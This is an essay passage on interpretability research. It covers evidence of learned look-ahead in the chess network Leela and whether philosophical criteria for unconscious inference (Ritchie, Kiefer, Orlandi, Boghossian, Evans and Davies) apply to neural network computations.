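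The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Solving a puzzle meant finding every move of the solution. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the network's training data, so it can't have solved most of the puzzles by looking up stored positions.

The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained may have learned an internal form of look-ahead, or it may have learned to evaluate positions very well without one. They describe it as an approximation of Stockfish's search algorithm. But they compared the network's answers with Stockfish's, and a network can match those answers without carrying out the search that produced them.

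Their test of depth is only slightly more informative. They trained smaller networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of weights:

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

The large improvement between four and eight layers suggests that several sequential steps are useful. But four layers did worse than two, which is strange, and I wouldn't put much weight on any single figure. 32 layers also did no better than 16, which might count against the idea that the networks used their extra layers to look further ahead, although deeper networks had to be narrower to keep the number of weights the same.

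Ruoss and colleagues also trained a small network to predict Stockfish's top move directly, in one pass per position. It solved 65.7% of the puzzles, compared with 83.3% for a network of the same size that scored each move separately. Much of the gap seems to come from the amount of training data, since each position provides about 30 scores but only one best move.

Some good judgements would be hard to reach by calculation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by the developers of the engine Leela Chess Zero, describes a position in which their network finds the only drawing move. The move sets up a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side can't break through. Looking ahead move by move is a poor way to discover a fortress, because nothing decisive happens however far one looks.

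Search still makes chess networks much stronger, even those that play well in a single pass. In a tournament run by Ruoss and colleagues, a Leela network was rated 2292 without search and 2858 with 400 search simulations per move. By the usual rating formula, the version with search would score about 96% against the version without it.

### Where the rook will land

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of future moves inside a network from the chess engine Leela. They turned off the engine's search and used only the network's policy output, which gives every legal move a probability in one forward pass. The network is a 15-layer transformer that processes the 64 squares of the board as a language model processes the words of a text. Each square has its own activity in every layer, so researchers can examine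 what the network computes at, say, h4 separately from what it computes at g6.

In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook on h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

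"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those in which a much smaller network gave any of the player's correct moves a probability above 10%. It kept the rest only if Leela gave each of those moves at least 50% and the opponent's reply was easy to predict, which left about 22,500 puzzles. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often because the player had sacrificed a piece there.

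For each puzzle, the researchers then looked for a small change to the board, such as an extra pawn, that made Leela's probability for the winning move fall below 10% but hardly affected the smaller network. The idea was to change a detail that matters mainly because of what happens later. They then patched activity from the altered position into a run on the original one, a single square and layer at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, which for a move with probability p are

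log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In layer 10, replacing the activity at the third move's destination reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The altered square and the first move's destination would be expected to matter anyway. Among the remaining squares, the most sensitive one in each puzzle gave an average reduction of only 0.55, enough to lower the probability from 50% to 37%.

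The most important square was the altered square in early layers, the third move's destination in middle layers, and the first move's destination in late layers. In the example, information about h4 would therefore influence the decision to move the knight to g6.

Much of this transfer seems to go through one attention head in layer 12. For any position, the head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares, which control how much information passes between them. The researchers set to zero only the weight that lets the first move's destination receive information from the third move's destination. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles the single weight mattered less, so the network must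 also have other ways to use the information.

Other heads connect squares the way pieces move. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues found 22 that follow the knight's moves, 27 that follow the bishop's and 29 that follow the rook's. The network could use a rook head to work out what a rook would attack from h4. To test this, the researchers took puzzles that continued beyond the third move and stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from its destination square. They left the connection to the piece's starting square intact, so the network could still represent the move. The log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking heads for other pieces, or information from a random square, had little effect.

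I think this is the best evidence of something like calculation, because it concerns what a piece would do on a square it hasn't reached yet. But these heads probably have simpler functions too, so some of the effect may be unrelated to future moves.

The researchers also trained a probe to predict the third move's destination, given the first move's. It was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. The accuracy is this high partly because the puzzles have only one good line and Leela solves all of them.

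Patching had no comparable effect at the destination of the opponent's reply, which is surprising because a player who looks ahead has to take the reply into account. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles. Most of their effects were also weaker when the reply landed on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, the single attention weight mattered less than the other 4,095 combined. The evidence is therefore strongest for sacrifices that the opponent immediately accepts.

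### Longer lines and second choices

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the fifth and seventh moves. Changing activity at the fifth move's destination affected Leela's choice in most kinds of puzzle, but the size of the effect varied widely between them. Changing activity at the seventh move's destination had only a small effect, and a probe could predict that destination only slightly better than in an untrained network. The seventh move, the player's fourth, therefore seems close to the limit of what the network can take into account.

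The attention head in layer 12 was also involved in these longer lines. It can pass information from the destination of the fifth or seventh move back to the destination of the first, and it responds to similar arrangements of squares at different points in a line. This suggests that the network reuses a general operation instead of learning a separate one for each distance. But the head matters more in lines that lead to checkmate, and another head in the same layer matters more in other lines.

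Probes could also find the opponent's moves, even though changing the activity at those squares had little direct effect on Leela's choice. The network may use this information in a way that patching one square at a time doesn't detect.

Jenner and colleagues had studied only one line of play per position. To find out whether Leela takes alternatives into account, Cruz searched about four million puzzles for positions in which its output was split between two first moves, each with its own clear continuation. Only about 600 met all the conditions. Disturbing the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect if the network took both continuations into account. However, some of the averages come from only a few dozen puzzles.

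Weighing two lines is much more limited than a general tree search, which examines many moves, several replies to each and further moves after those, then uses the final positions to choose the first move. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are 27,000 possible lines of three moves and about 22 billion of seven. A 15-layer network can process many things in parallel, but it can't represent each of these lines separately. If it looks seven moves ahead, it must already have narrowed down the possibilities, and recognising patterns is a likely way to do that.

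### The preferred move in each layer

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move the same network would choose if it stopped early. They read a prediction directly from the activity at each layer, much as Csordás and colleagues did with language models. They then treated each layer as a separate player and had these players compete against one another.

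With no layers, the player had a rating of 351. After twelve of the fifteen layers its rating was 1117, and after all fifteen it was 2268. The last three layers therefore provided about 60% of the improvement. The sharp rise begins with the layer that contains the attention head Jenner and colleagues identified, which is consistent with look-ahead contributing to the rise. However, earlier layers may contain useful information in a form that the output can't yet use, in which case their ratings are too low.

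The network's preferred move changes across layers, rather than being settled early and gaining confidence. In one mate-in-two puzzle, its top choice went from queen moves to captures, checks, a quiet rook move and finally the winning knight sacrifice. Across many positions, the ranking of moves in the middle layers was almost unrelated to the final ranking. The language models, by contrast, approached their final prediction steadily in the second half of their layers.

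In some puzzles, the right move appeared in an intermediate layer and then disappeared. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles using nearly the same conditions as Jenner and colleagues. They repeated the earlier tests on them and still found signs of look-ahead. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Setting the same single attention weight to zero again reduced the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases.

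The researchers think a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68% Leela chose a quiet move instead. When they changed the activity in a late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. But on a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change also led it to solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. The change may therefore have worked partly by making the network more likely to play risky moves, which tends to help in puzzles, and not only by uncovering solutions it had already found.

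More than a fifth of the forgotten puzzles are checkmates in two. A search program plays a forced checkmate when it finds one, but in Leela the result of looking ahead seems to be one of several influences on the move, and a general tendency towards safe moves can outweigh it. A single forward pass can therefore include something like calculation and something like the intuition Simon described.

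### Calculation or remembered continuations

Another explanation for these results is that Leela learned patterns together with the moves that usually follow them. A knight sacrifice that opens a column for a rook is a familiar way to attack a king, and the network may have stored the whole sequence as one pattern. The activity at h4 would then predict the rook move and affect the choice of the knight move, even if the network never worked out what the rook would do there. Cruz acknowledges that the evidence can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

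The evidence doesn't fit very well with a simple version of the idea that Leela relies on stored sequences. Moving or removing one piece can make Leela abandon the winning move, while the same change hardly affects the smaller network. Any stored sequences must therefore include the details that determine whether the sequence works. The experiment with the piece-movement heads suggests that the consequences of the third move matter, and the head in layer 12 does similar work at different distances. A large enough collection of detailed patterns could still produce all these results. But such patterns differ less from calculation as they cover more pieces, squares and distances and more accurately reflect whether the continuation works.

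So far, researchers have mostly damaged the representation of a future move and shown that Leela becomes less likely to choose its original move. In a more decisive experiment, similar to the one that replaced Texas with California, they would insert the representation of a different third move and check whether Leela then plays the first move that prepares it. Cruz also suggests testing the network on versions of chess with slightly different rules, where a familiar continuation might no longer work.

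All three studies of Leela's look-ahead used puzzles with a clear winning line, and Jenner and colleagues deliberately chose ones that are hard to solve without looking ahead. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In a quiet position with several reasonable moves, it may choose one without representing any of the moves that could follow, much as Simon thought a master could.

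## Whether the computation found counts as inference

When a network gives up its knight because of what its rook could do afterwards, whether it has inferred that the sacrifice works depends on what counts as inference, and there is no agreed definition. Philosophers who argue about this often accept much the same account of how the visual system processes information, but disagree about what else such a process needs to count as inference. Several give criteria precise enough to apply to trained networks.

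### Recognition as an induction problem

J. Brendan Ritchie defends unconscious inference in *Recognizing why vision is inferential*, but begins by rejecting the usual argument for it. Helmholtz's followers argue that what reaches the eye fits many arrangements of objects, so the visual system must infer which one is present. Ritchie replies that when the shaded disc looks like a bump, the visual system may work in a way that favours light from above, without representing any assumption about light. Other shading or shadows easily override this preference. Seeing the bump may therefore require only combining cues that are all present now.

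Recognising an osprey is different, because the light, distance and angle are never exactly the same twice. Ritchie argues that this makes recognition a problem of induction, for three reasons. It is diachronic, since it relates a present view to past ones. It is empirical, since it depends on what the viewer has learned from experience. It is extrapolative, since the viewer has to generalise to new conditions.

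Ritchie compares two pictures. The first shows distant birds on a raised nest in a waterway. You can't see what they are, but if you know why people put up such nests, you can work out that they are probably ospreys. The second shows an osprey in flight, and you just see it as an osprey. Everyone agrees that the first case involves inference, and Ritchie wants to show that the second has enough in common with it to count as inference too.

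He counts a process that solves an induction problem as inferential only if it meets further conditions. It needs a representation of the present scene and others that carry knowledge from the past. Their content has to be distal, meaning that it concerns things in the world and not the pattern of light on the eye. It also has to be robust, meaning that a representation keeps its content even when it occurs without the thing it represents. If someone mistakes a goshawk for an osprey, their osprey representation still means "osprey", which is why they are mistaken.

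The process also needs a memory store and a "bare inferential transition", a term Ritchie takes from Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum. In such a transition, once the system represents the premises, its architecture reliably produces the conclusion. The system doesn't have to represent a rule that links them. Some philosophers argue that neural networks don't infer anything because they don't represent rules. Ritchie replies that inference can't always require a represented rule. If you had to represent "from P, and if P then Q, conclude Q" before you could draw a conclusion, you would need another rule for applying that one, and so on without end.

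His most concrete version of the process is geometric. Suppose a visual system scores every bird from 0 to 1 on how hooked its beak is and how white its underside is. Past ospreys cluster around (0.9, 0.9), eagles around (0.9, 0.3) and herons around (0.1, 0.5). A new bird scores (0.8, 0.7). It is about 0.22 from the centre of the osprey cluster, 0.41 from the eagle centre and 0.73 from the heron centre, so the system labels it an osprey. A real system would use many more dimensions, and each category would occupy a region of the space. Ritchie points out that the medieval scholar Ibn al-Haytham had much the same theory, that we recognise a thing by its similarity to things we have seen before.

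The last layer of an image network works in a broadly similar way, since it divides the space of possible activity into regions, one for each label. But the argument assumes a lot, as Ritchie partly acknowledges. It requires that a region of the space can have content and that applying a decision rule to a point counts as a bare inferential transition. He also treats the space itself as a long-term memory. In a trained network, though, the weights fix the regions and the network doesn't retrieve anything when it labels a picture, so counting the space as a memory would mean that every trained classifier has one.

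Dreyfus described something very similar, in which past experience shapes a landscape of valleys and a new input settles into one of them. He took this as a model of recognition without inference, but Ritchie would have good reason to call it inferential. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what to call learned similarity.

However, Ritchie's criteria exclude some ways of recognising things. A classifier that compares raw pixels with those of stored photographs has a point in a space and a rule, but its representation of the picture is about light intensities, so its content isn't distal. By this standard, the pictures of clocks that Baldock and colleagues could classify from raw pixels didn't need an inference. To make an inference in Ritchie's sense, a network must first turn pixels into a representation of something about the object, so it needs at least one intermediate result.

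He thinks "unconscious inference" can be a scientifically useful term if seeing and thinking share features that help explain vision, even though the term only partly matches ordinary usage. He doesn't claim that the computation is inference in the everyday sense.

### Making a set of beliefs more coherent

Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, makes the bolder claim that perception involves inference in the full, ordinary sense. He relies on the philosopher Gilbert Harman's account of inference as a change in a person's whole set of beliefs. The change should make the set more coherent and better at explaining things, while altering it as little as possible.

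This account covers cases that don't look like reasoning from premises to a conclusion. Suppose you believe that all ospreys have white undersides, and you see what you take to be an osprey with a dark one. You might decide that it isn't an osprey, that it is in shadow, or that your generalisation was wrong. From logic alone, you can conclude only that your beliefs conflict. Which one to give up depends on everything else you believe, and it may well be one of your premises.

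Kiefer argues that some neural networks do this. His clearest example is a network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski described in 1983. Each unit stands for a hypothesis, and its current state marks that hypothesis as true (on) or false (off). Connections have the same strength in both directions, and are positive between hypotheses that support each other and negative between those that conflict. With the input held fixed, the units keep updating one another until the network settles.

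Each update has the same form as Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. In terms of odds, the rule is

log odds after = log odds before + log (how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true)

For example, suppose one large bird in ten at a certain lake is an osprey, so the odds are 1 to 9. If a hooked beak is six times as likely on an osprey as on the other birds, seeing one changes the odds to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40%. In the network, a unit's threshold supplies the log of the starting odds, and its connection to the evidence supplies the log of the factor by which the evidence multiplies them. The activation function then turns the resulting log odds into the probability that the unit switches on. As the network settles, it tends to lower its energy, a measure of how badly the current hypotheses fit the input and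 one another. Kiefer takes this process to be a physical form of Harman's search for coherence.

The match with Bayes's rule is weak evidence on its own, because a single neuron with the same activation function in an ordinary feed-forward network also fits the formula. Kiefer's argument depends mostly on the settling, in which each hypothesis can change in response to all the others.

A feed-forward pass has no settling of this kind. Kiefer discusses the Helmholtz machine, a later network by Hinton and colleagues that can recognise an input in one pass from the bottom layer to the top. He concedes that it "arguably does not implement true coherence-maximizing inference in Harman's sense", although its training does make its representations more coherent. He also favours the theory that a system represents the world by having a structure that mirrors it, as a map does, and says this theory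 may exclude simple feed-forward systems. So although Kiefer takes perceptual inference literally, he gives little support to the claim that a single forward pass is an inference.

### Representing the result without representing the premises

Nico Orlandi accepts that vision produces representations, such as the experience of a bump or a bird, but denies that it uses any representations in producing them. In her 2014 book *The Innocent Eye*, she compares the visual system to an optical smoke detector. The detector works because smoke deflects light, and adding that the detector represents this fact would explain nothing. In her view, the visual system is likewise wired to suit a world where light usually comes from above. She mentions neural networks as examples of systems wired to fit their environment without representing its regularities.

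One of her main arguments is that we may not need the visual system's supposed assumptions to explain what we see. If the system assumes that light comes from above because light does come from above, she asks, why not explain what we see by the light itself?

Michael Rescorla's review of *The Innocent Eye* answers with an example from physics, in which the force on a planet explains its acceleration even though the masses of nearby bodies explain the force. Experiments on networks support his point. The training photographs explain why Stevens and colleagues found a "blue feathers" feature in an image network. But when they turned the feature down, the network's label changed while the training photographs stayed the same, so an explanation that left out the feature couldn't account for the change.

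Rescorla also points out that experience can change what the visual system expects. In 2004, Wendy Adams and colleagues changed people's tendency to see objects as lit from above by exposing them to an environment with unusual lighting. In 2007, Marc Ernst exposed people to objects whose brightness and stiffness went together, which they normally don't, and stiffer objects then looked brighter to them. If the visual system represents probabilities, a change in those probabilities can explain such effects. Orlandi can say only that the wiring changed, and Rescorla objects that she doesn't explain why a given history produces a given wiring.

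This objection is weaker against her view of artificial networks, because we know how their history produces their wiring. Training adjusts each weight in whatever direction reduces the network's errors, and we can describe this procedure without mentioning beliefs or probabilities. But a reader couldn't predict what the network will do next from a list of millions of adjusted weights, whereas they could from the description "it now treats brightness as a sign of stiffness".

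Mole and Zhao (2015), in *Vision and abstraction*, try to refute Orlandi by her own standards. She holds that storing information isn't enough for representation, since all sorts of processes do that. The information should also concern something absent, which affects the senses only partly or not at all, and something distal, which stays the same while the pattern of stimulation changes.

In one experiment, 56 students watched 400 arrays of coloured discs over 15 minutes. For half of the students, the colours followed a hidden rule. For example, a red disc always appeared immediately to the left of a blue one, although the pair could be anywhere in the array. For the other half, a red disc could have any of the other colours beside it. After a break of about two minutes, a single disc flashed up for a tenth of a second, and three seconds later the students clicked on where it had been. Those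 who had seen the fixed pairs placed a lone red disc slightly further to the right, towards where its blue partner would have been, though they showed no awareness of the rule.

Mole and Zhao argue that the stored information concerns a blue disc that is no longer there, and a relation between colours that holds wherever the pair falls on the retina. This information therefore meets both of Orlandi's conditions. The three-second delay weakens the argument, because Orlandi allows visual experiences to affect memory afterwards, and the students may have seen the disc in the right place but misremembered where it was. Mole and Zhao reply that the effect would be no less visual if memory and attention played a role in it. Still, the experiment is better evidence that people store abstract regularities than that they use them to produce what they see, and it doesn't test whether they use them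 to recognise an object.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Paul Boghossian sets a much higher standard. According to his Taking Condition, a thinker infers something only if they take their premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. Suppose the thought of an osprey makes you think of your uncle. The first thought causes the second, but you don't take it to support the second, so by this standard you haven't inferred anything.

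Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, explain why many philosophers find the condition attractive. It separates inference from association. It also allows for bad inferences, because a thinker can take premises to support a conclusion when they don't. And it makes inferring something a person does rather than something that happens inside them.

Philosophers disagree about what "taking" involves. It might be a further belief or, as Boghossian prefers, a matter of following a rule. John Broome thinks a thinker must be disposed both to draw the conclusion and to find it right. Kiefer objects that animals that never assess their own thinking can plausibly still reason, and that people sometimes wake from a nap with the solution to a problem. On his much weaker reading, a thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion if the thinker is regularly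 disposed to go from the premises to the conclusion and the transition tends to lead from truths to truths.

Ludwig and Munroe use the Taking Condition to argue against unconscious inference in vision. Their example is the rule that an object's perceived size is proportional to its perceived distance multiplied by the angle it takes up in the visual field. If two bars take up the same angle but one seems twice as far away, that one should look twice as long. Theorists often suggest that the visual system knows and applies this rule. Ludwig and Munroe reply that anyone who infers size this way must have concepts such as angle, distance and multiplication, and must be able to use them elsewhere. A young child may see sizes correctly without these concepts. The inference would then have to belong to a separate reasoner inside the child, and there is no other evidence of one.

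Even if there were such a reasoner, they argue, its own thinking would need an explanation. That explanation either refers to another reasoner, and so on forever, or ends with a mechanism that doesn't reason. If a mechanism is enough at some level, theorists could have used one from the start.

This argument is strong against a reasoner that theorists introduce only to explain what a person sees, but weaker against the intermediate states themselves. Ludwig and Munroe say that the only possible reason to believe in unconscious inferences is that they would help explain the person's abilities. But in a network, researchers can find an internal state, replace it with another and predict the new answer. This is independent evidence of how the states lead to one another, though it doesn't show that there is a thinker.

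Ludwig and Munroe still find it useful to talk about inference, though they don't think anything in the visual system draws a conclusion. They borrow the psychologist Egon Brunswik's word "ratiomorphic" for a process whose causal structure matches a piece of reasoning, even though its states needn't mean anything. Treating size perception as a calculation, for example, helps researchers predict illusions, since false information about distance should make a person misperceive size.

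They deny that matching structure is enough for representation. The cars in one row of a car park might correspond exactly to those in the next, but neither row represents the other. They argue that a map represents a city because people use it to find their way around, and that nobody uses the states inside a visual system in this way.

### A hundred sentences and twenty words

Gareth Evans and Martin Davies offer a test that doesn't depend on the definition of inference. In 1981 Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which combine into 100 sentences. One name refers to John and another to Harry, and one predicate means "is bald" and another "is happy".

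Someone who understands all 100 sentences might have 100 separate dispositions, one for each sentence, as if they had memorized a phrasebook. Or they might have 20, one for each word, and understand each sentence through its two words. Both people would give the same answers, so we couldn't tell them apart by asking what the sentences mean.

But the two could lose their abilities in different ways. If the second person loses the name "John", they stop understanding all ten sentences about John but still understand the other 90. The first person could lose "John is bald" and still understand "John is happy". Learning also provides evidence, because a person with a disposition for each word needs to learn a new name only once to understand it with all ten predicates. In 1987, Davies added evidence from revision. If one state is responsible for a word, a person who changes what they take the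 word to mean should also change how they understand every sentence that contains it.

Crispin Wright (1986), in *Theory of Meaning a Philosophical Project?*, reports that Evans attributed dispositions to speakers, not beliefs about their language. On this view, a theory of a speaker's tacit knowledge is right if it matches the causal structure behind those dispositions. *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), a survey chapter on this debate, likewise concludes that such knowledge isn't a genuine belief or any other state of that kind. The test can therefore reveal a shared cause without settling whether anyone believes or infers anything.

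Researchers can apply the test to networks with ablation and patching. Suppose a language model, given any of 100 cities (ten in each of ten states), can name the capital, largest city and governor of that city's state. It might store 300 separate answers, or it might store each city's state (100 facts) and three facts about each state (30 facts). If it uses the shared facts, silencing its representation of Texas should destroy the 30 answers for Texas cities and leave the other 270 intact.

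Ablation alone can't distinguish a shared state from separate answers, because 30 separately stored answers about Texas might be close enough together for the same damage to remove them all. Losing all 300 answers would be even less informative, since the researchers might simply have broken something the model needs for every question. Patching is more informative because it corresponds to revision. If researchers replace Texas with California while the model is answering questions about Dallas, a model with a shared state should name California's capital, largest city and governor. In a model with separate answers, no single replacement should change all three correctly.

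Massoli and colleagues ran a particularly direct version of this test on looped transformers, and the models passed. When the researchers copied in activity from another route to the same entity, the answer almost never changed. The states were interchangeable because they stood for the same entity, as the theory of shared causes predicts.

Davies denied that neural networks could have tacit knowledge, but Budding (2025) argues in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models can meet his conditions for it, and that some probably do. One of her examples is a 2022 experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights so that its output placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. After the edit, the output also put the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. If the model had stored each sentence about the tower separately, changing one would not have altered the others.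 Budding calls the evidence preliminary.

She also explains why behaviour alone isn't enough. A network that sorts cats from dogs may conform equally to the rule that cats have pointed ears and the rule that cats have slit pupils. Testing it on new pictures could show which rule better describes its answers, but not which internal state produces them.

A coin-sorting machine can also pass the Evans and Davies test, because if the lever that responds to weight breaks, all the heavy coins go to the wrong bins together. So passing isn't sufficient for inference. Failing is more damaging to a claim of inference, because a system with a separate response to every input has no shared premise that could support several conclusions.

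### Applying the criteria to four cases

The cases here are the car detector in InceptionV1, the recall of an athlete's sport, the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the chess move that depends on a later rook move. Orlandi wrote about vision, as did Ludwig and Munroe, so applying their criteria to language and chess extends them beyond their original purpose.

| Criterion | Car | Athlete | Dallas | Chess |
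|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boghossian: a thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Harman's account, as Kiefer uses it | Falls short | Falls short | Falls short | Falls short |
| Ritchie: induction from distal, robust representations | Depends on what "wheel" means | Fails | Passes, except that the problem may not be inductive | Passes |
| Orlandi: intermediate states represent something absent and distal | Depends on what "absent" means | Fails | Passes | Passes |
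| Ludwig and Munroe: structure matches a piece of reasoning | Passes, judging by the weights | Fails | Passes | Passes in some puzzles |
| Evans and Davies: one state behind many answers | Not yet tested | Mixed | Passes so far | Partly passes |

None of the four cases meets the Taking Condition as Boghossian understands it, because he has conscious, deliberate reasoning in mind. Further experiments on features and circuits are unlikely to change this. On Kiefer's weak reading, the condition requires little more than that a network reliably goes from one state to another that fits the first, so the Dallas case would easily meet it. Whether these cases meet the condition therefore depends only on how "taking" is defined.

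An intermediate standard might require a state that tracks whether the evidence is good enough and blocks the answer if it isn't. The features for familiar and unfamiliar names in Gemma come closest to meeting this standard, since strengthening one of them can make a model refuse a question it could otherwise answer. But they track whether the model has information about someone, not whether one fact supports another.

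Harman's account also excludes all four, though less firmly. In InceptionV1, a later layer can't change what an earlier one has already computed. Its pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other at each step over three layers, which is slightly similar to settling. A transformer is less restricted, because a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added to the running total. Leela's preferred move also changes a great deal from layer to layer, and a tendency towards safe play can outweigh a winning sacrifice. That is a kind of balancing, but nobody has shown that Leela revises its representation of the later rook move to fit the rest of its evaluation.

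#### The car detector

Labelling a new photograph of a car is clearly an induction problem in Ritchie's sense. The network also has something like premises, because windows near the top and wheels near the bottom both raise the activation of the car neuron. It is less clear whether the "wheel" neuron represents wheels. If it responds to a dark ring on a plate, it may have mistaken the ring for a wheel, or it may have correctly represented a dark ring. Ritchie requires robust content, so it matters which is true, but we can't tell from the weights. Tests with drawings, like those on the curve detectors, could narrow down what the neuron responds to, but we would still need a theory of content to decide which of those responses are mistakes.

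Orlandi's criteria raise a different problem, which is deciding what counts as absent. A neuron that responds to wheels of many sizes and in many kinds of light would represent something distal. But the wheel is in the picture, so it is absent only in the weak sense that the camera doesn't capture all of it. Accepting that sense would make nearly every object we see absent, while rejecting it would rule out the wheel neuron and much of what other people would call visual representation.

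To apply the Evans and Davies test, researchers would have to silence the wheel neurons and check whether the labels for several kinds of vehicle weaken together while the label "osprey" does not.

#### The athlete's name

Recalling that Michael Jordan plays basketball takes several sequential operations and draws on the past, but it involves little extrapolation, because the two tokens of the name are always the same and only the surrounding text differs. Recognising his name in print is hardly an induction problem, as recognising him in a new photograph would be. The network also has nothing like premises. Researchers instead found a mixture of scrambled names and gradually clearer information about the answer, the sport.

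This case fits Orlandi's view of vision quite well, even though it isn't visual. The network produces a state that represents "plays basketball", but it doesn't seem to use other representations as premises to reach that state. For the same reason, the process doesn't match any extended piece of reasoning. A person explaining the answer would go straight from the name to the sport, with no steps corresponding to the five layers of lookup in Pythia.

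The result of the Evans and Davies test depends on which answers one groups together. When Guo and colleagues retrained the early lookup layers to remove the facts about who plays basketball, the models mostly stopped answering correctly in multiple-choice questions as well as in the original sentences. The same stored fact therefore seems to support answers to differently worded questions. But when Google DeepMind's team silenced single neurons in Pythia, the effect on one fact about Jordan was almost unrelated to the effect on another. At least among those neurons, the team found no shared "Jordan" state that all the facts depend on.

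#### The capital of Texas

The Dallas question best matches ordinary reasoning. The prompt doesn't mention Texas, so the model's representation of Texas concerns something absent. Its content also seems robust, because when researchers turned on the California features in a question about Dallas, the model answered as if the city were in California. The question may not be an induction problem, since someone who knows both facts can deduce the answer without generalising to new conditions. Ritchie allows that unconscious deduction could also count as inference if it meets similar requirements on representations and transitions.

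The step from Texas to Austin counts as a bare inferential transition if such a transition only has to lead reliably from one representation to another that fits it. One might require more, because the later layers may just add a boost for everything Texan to a boost for every capital. That addition would still be a reliable transition between representations, but it would look less like applying the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

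The swap from Texas to California is the sort of revision Davies had in mind, and the model passed that test. A fuller test would make the same swap in questions about Houston and Lubbock, and then in questions about the governor or the largest city. Success would also bear on whether the model's internal state representing Texas resembles a belief. The philosopher Stephen Stich held that beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning they can combine with almost any other belief to produce new conclusions. An internal state that helped only with questions about capitals would be less like a belief than one available for any question about Texas.

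#### The rook move

In the chess puzzles, the rook hasn't reached h4 when the network chooses its knight move, so a state that represents the rook there represents something absent. The state is distal in the sense that it concerns a piece on a square, although the board is this network's entire environment and never appears from a different angle. Damaging the state makes the network less likely to choose the winning move, especially in puzzles where the opponent has to accept a sacrifice. In those puzzles, the process matches a short piece of reasoning: the knight move forces the pawn to capture, the rook can then give checkmate, so the knight move is the right choice.

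The Evans and Davies test helps address the worry that Leela merely remembers whole sequences of moves. If it stored every sequence separately, we would not expect the same parts to be involved across many positions. Yet the heads that follow a piece's moves mattered in most of the longer puzzles that Jenner and colleagues tested, and one head in layer 12 seems to do similar work at several distances. This is evidence of shared causes, but most of it comes from damaging parts of the network. Researchers have not yet inserted a different rook move and checked whether Leela changes its first move to suit it.

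Ritchie's criteria don't distinguish calculation from memory here. A network that matched the position to a familiar attacking pattern and retrieved the usual continuation would have a representation of the present, a memory store and a reliable transition between them, so it would be making an inference in Ritchie's sense. Simon would have called the same process recognition, and used it to explain why a master doesn't need to calculate.
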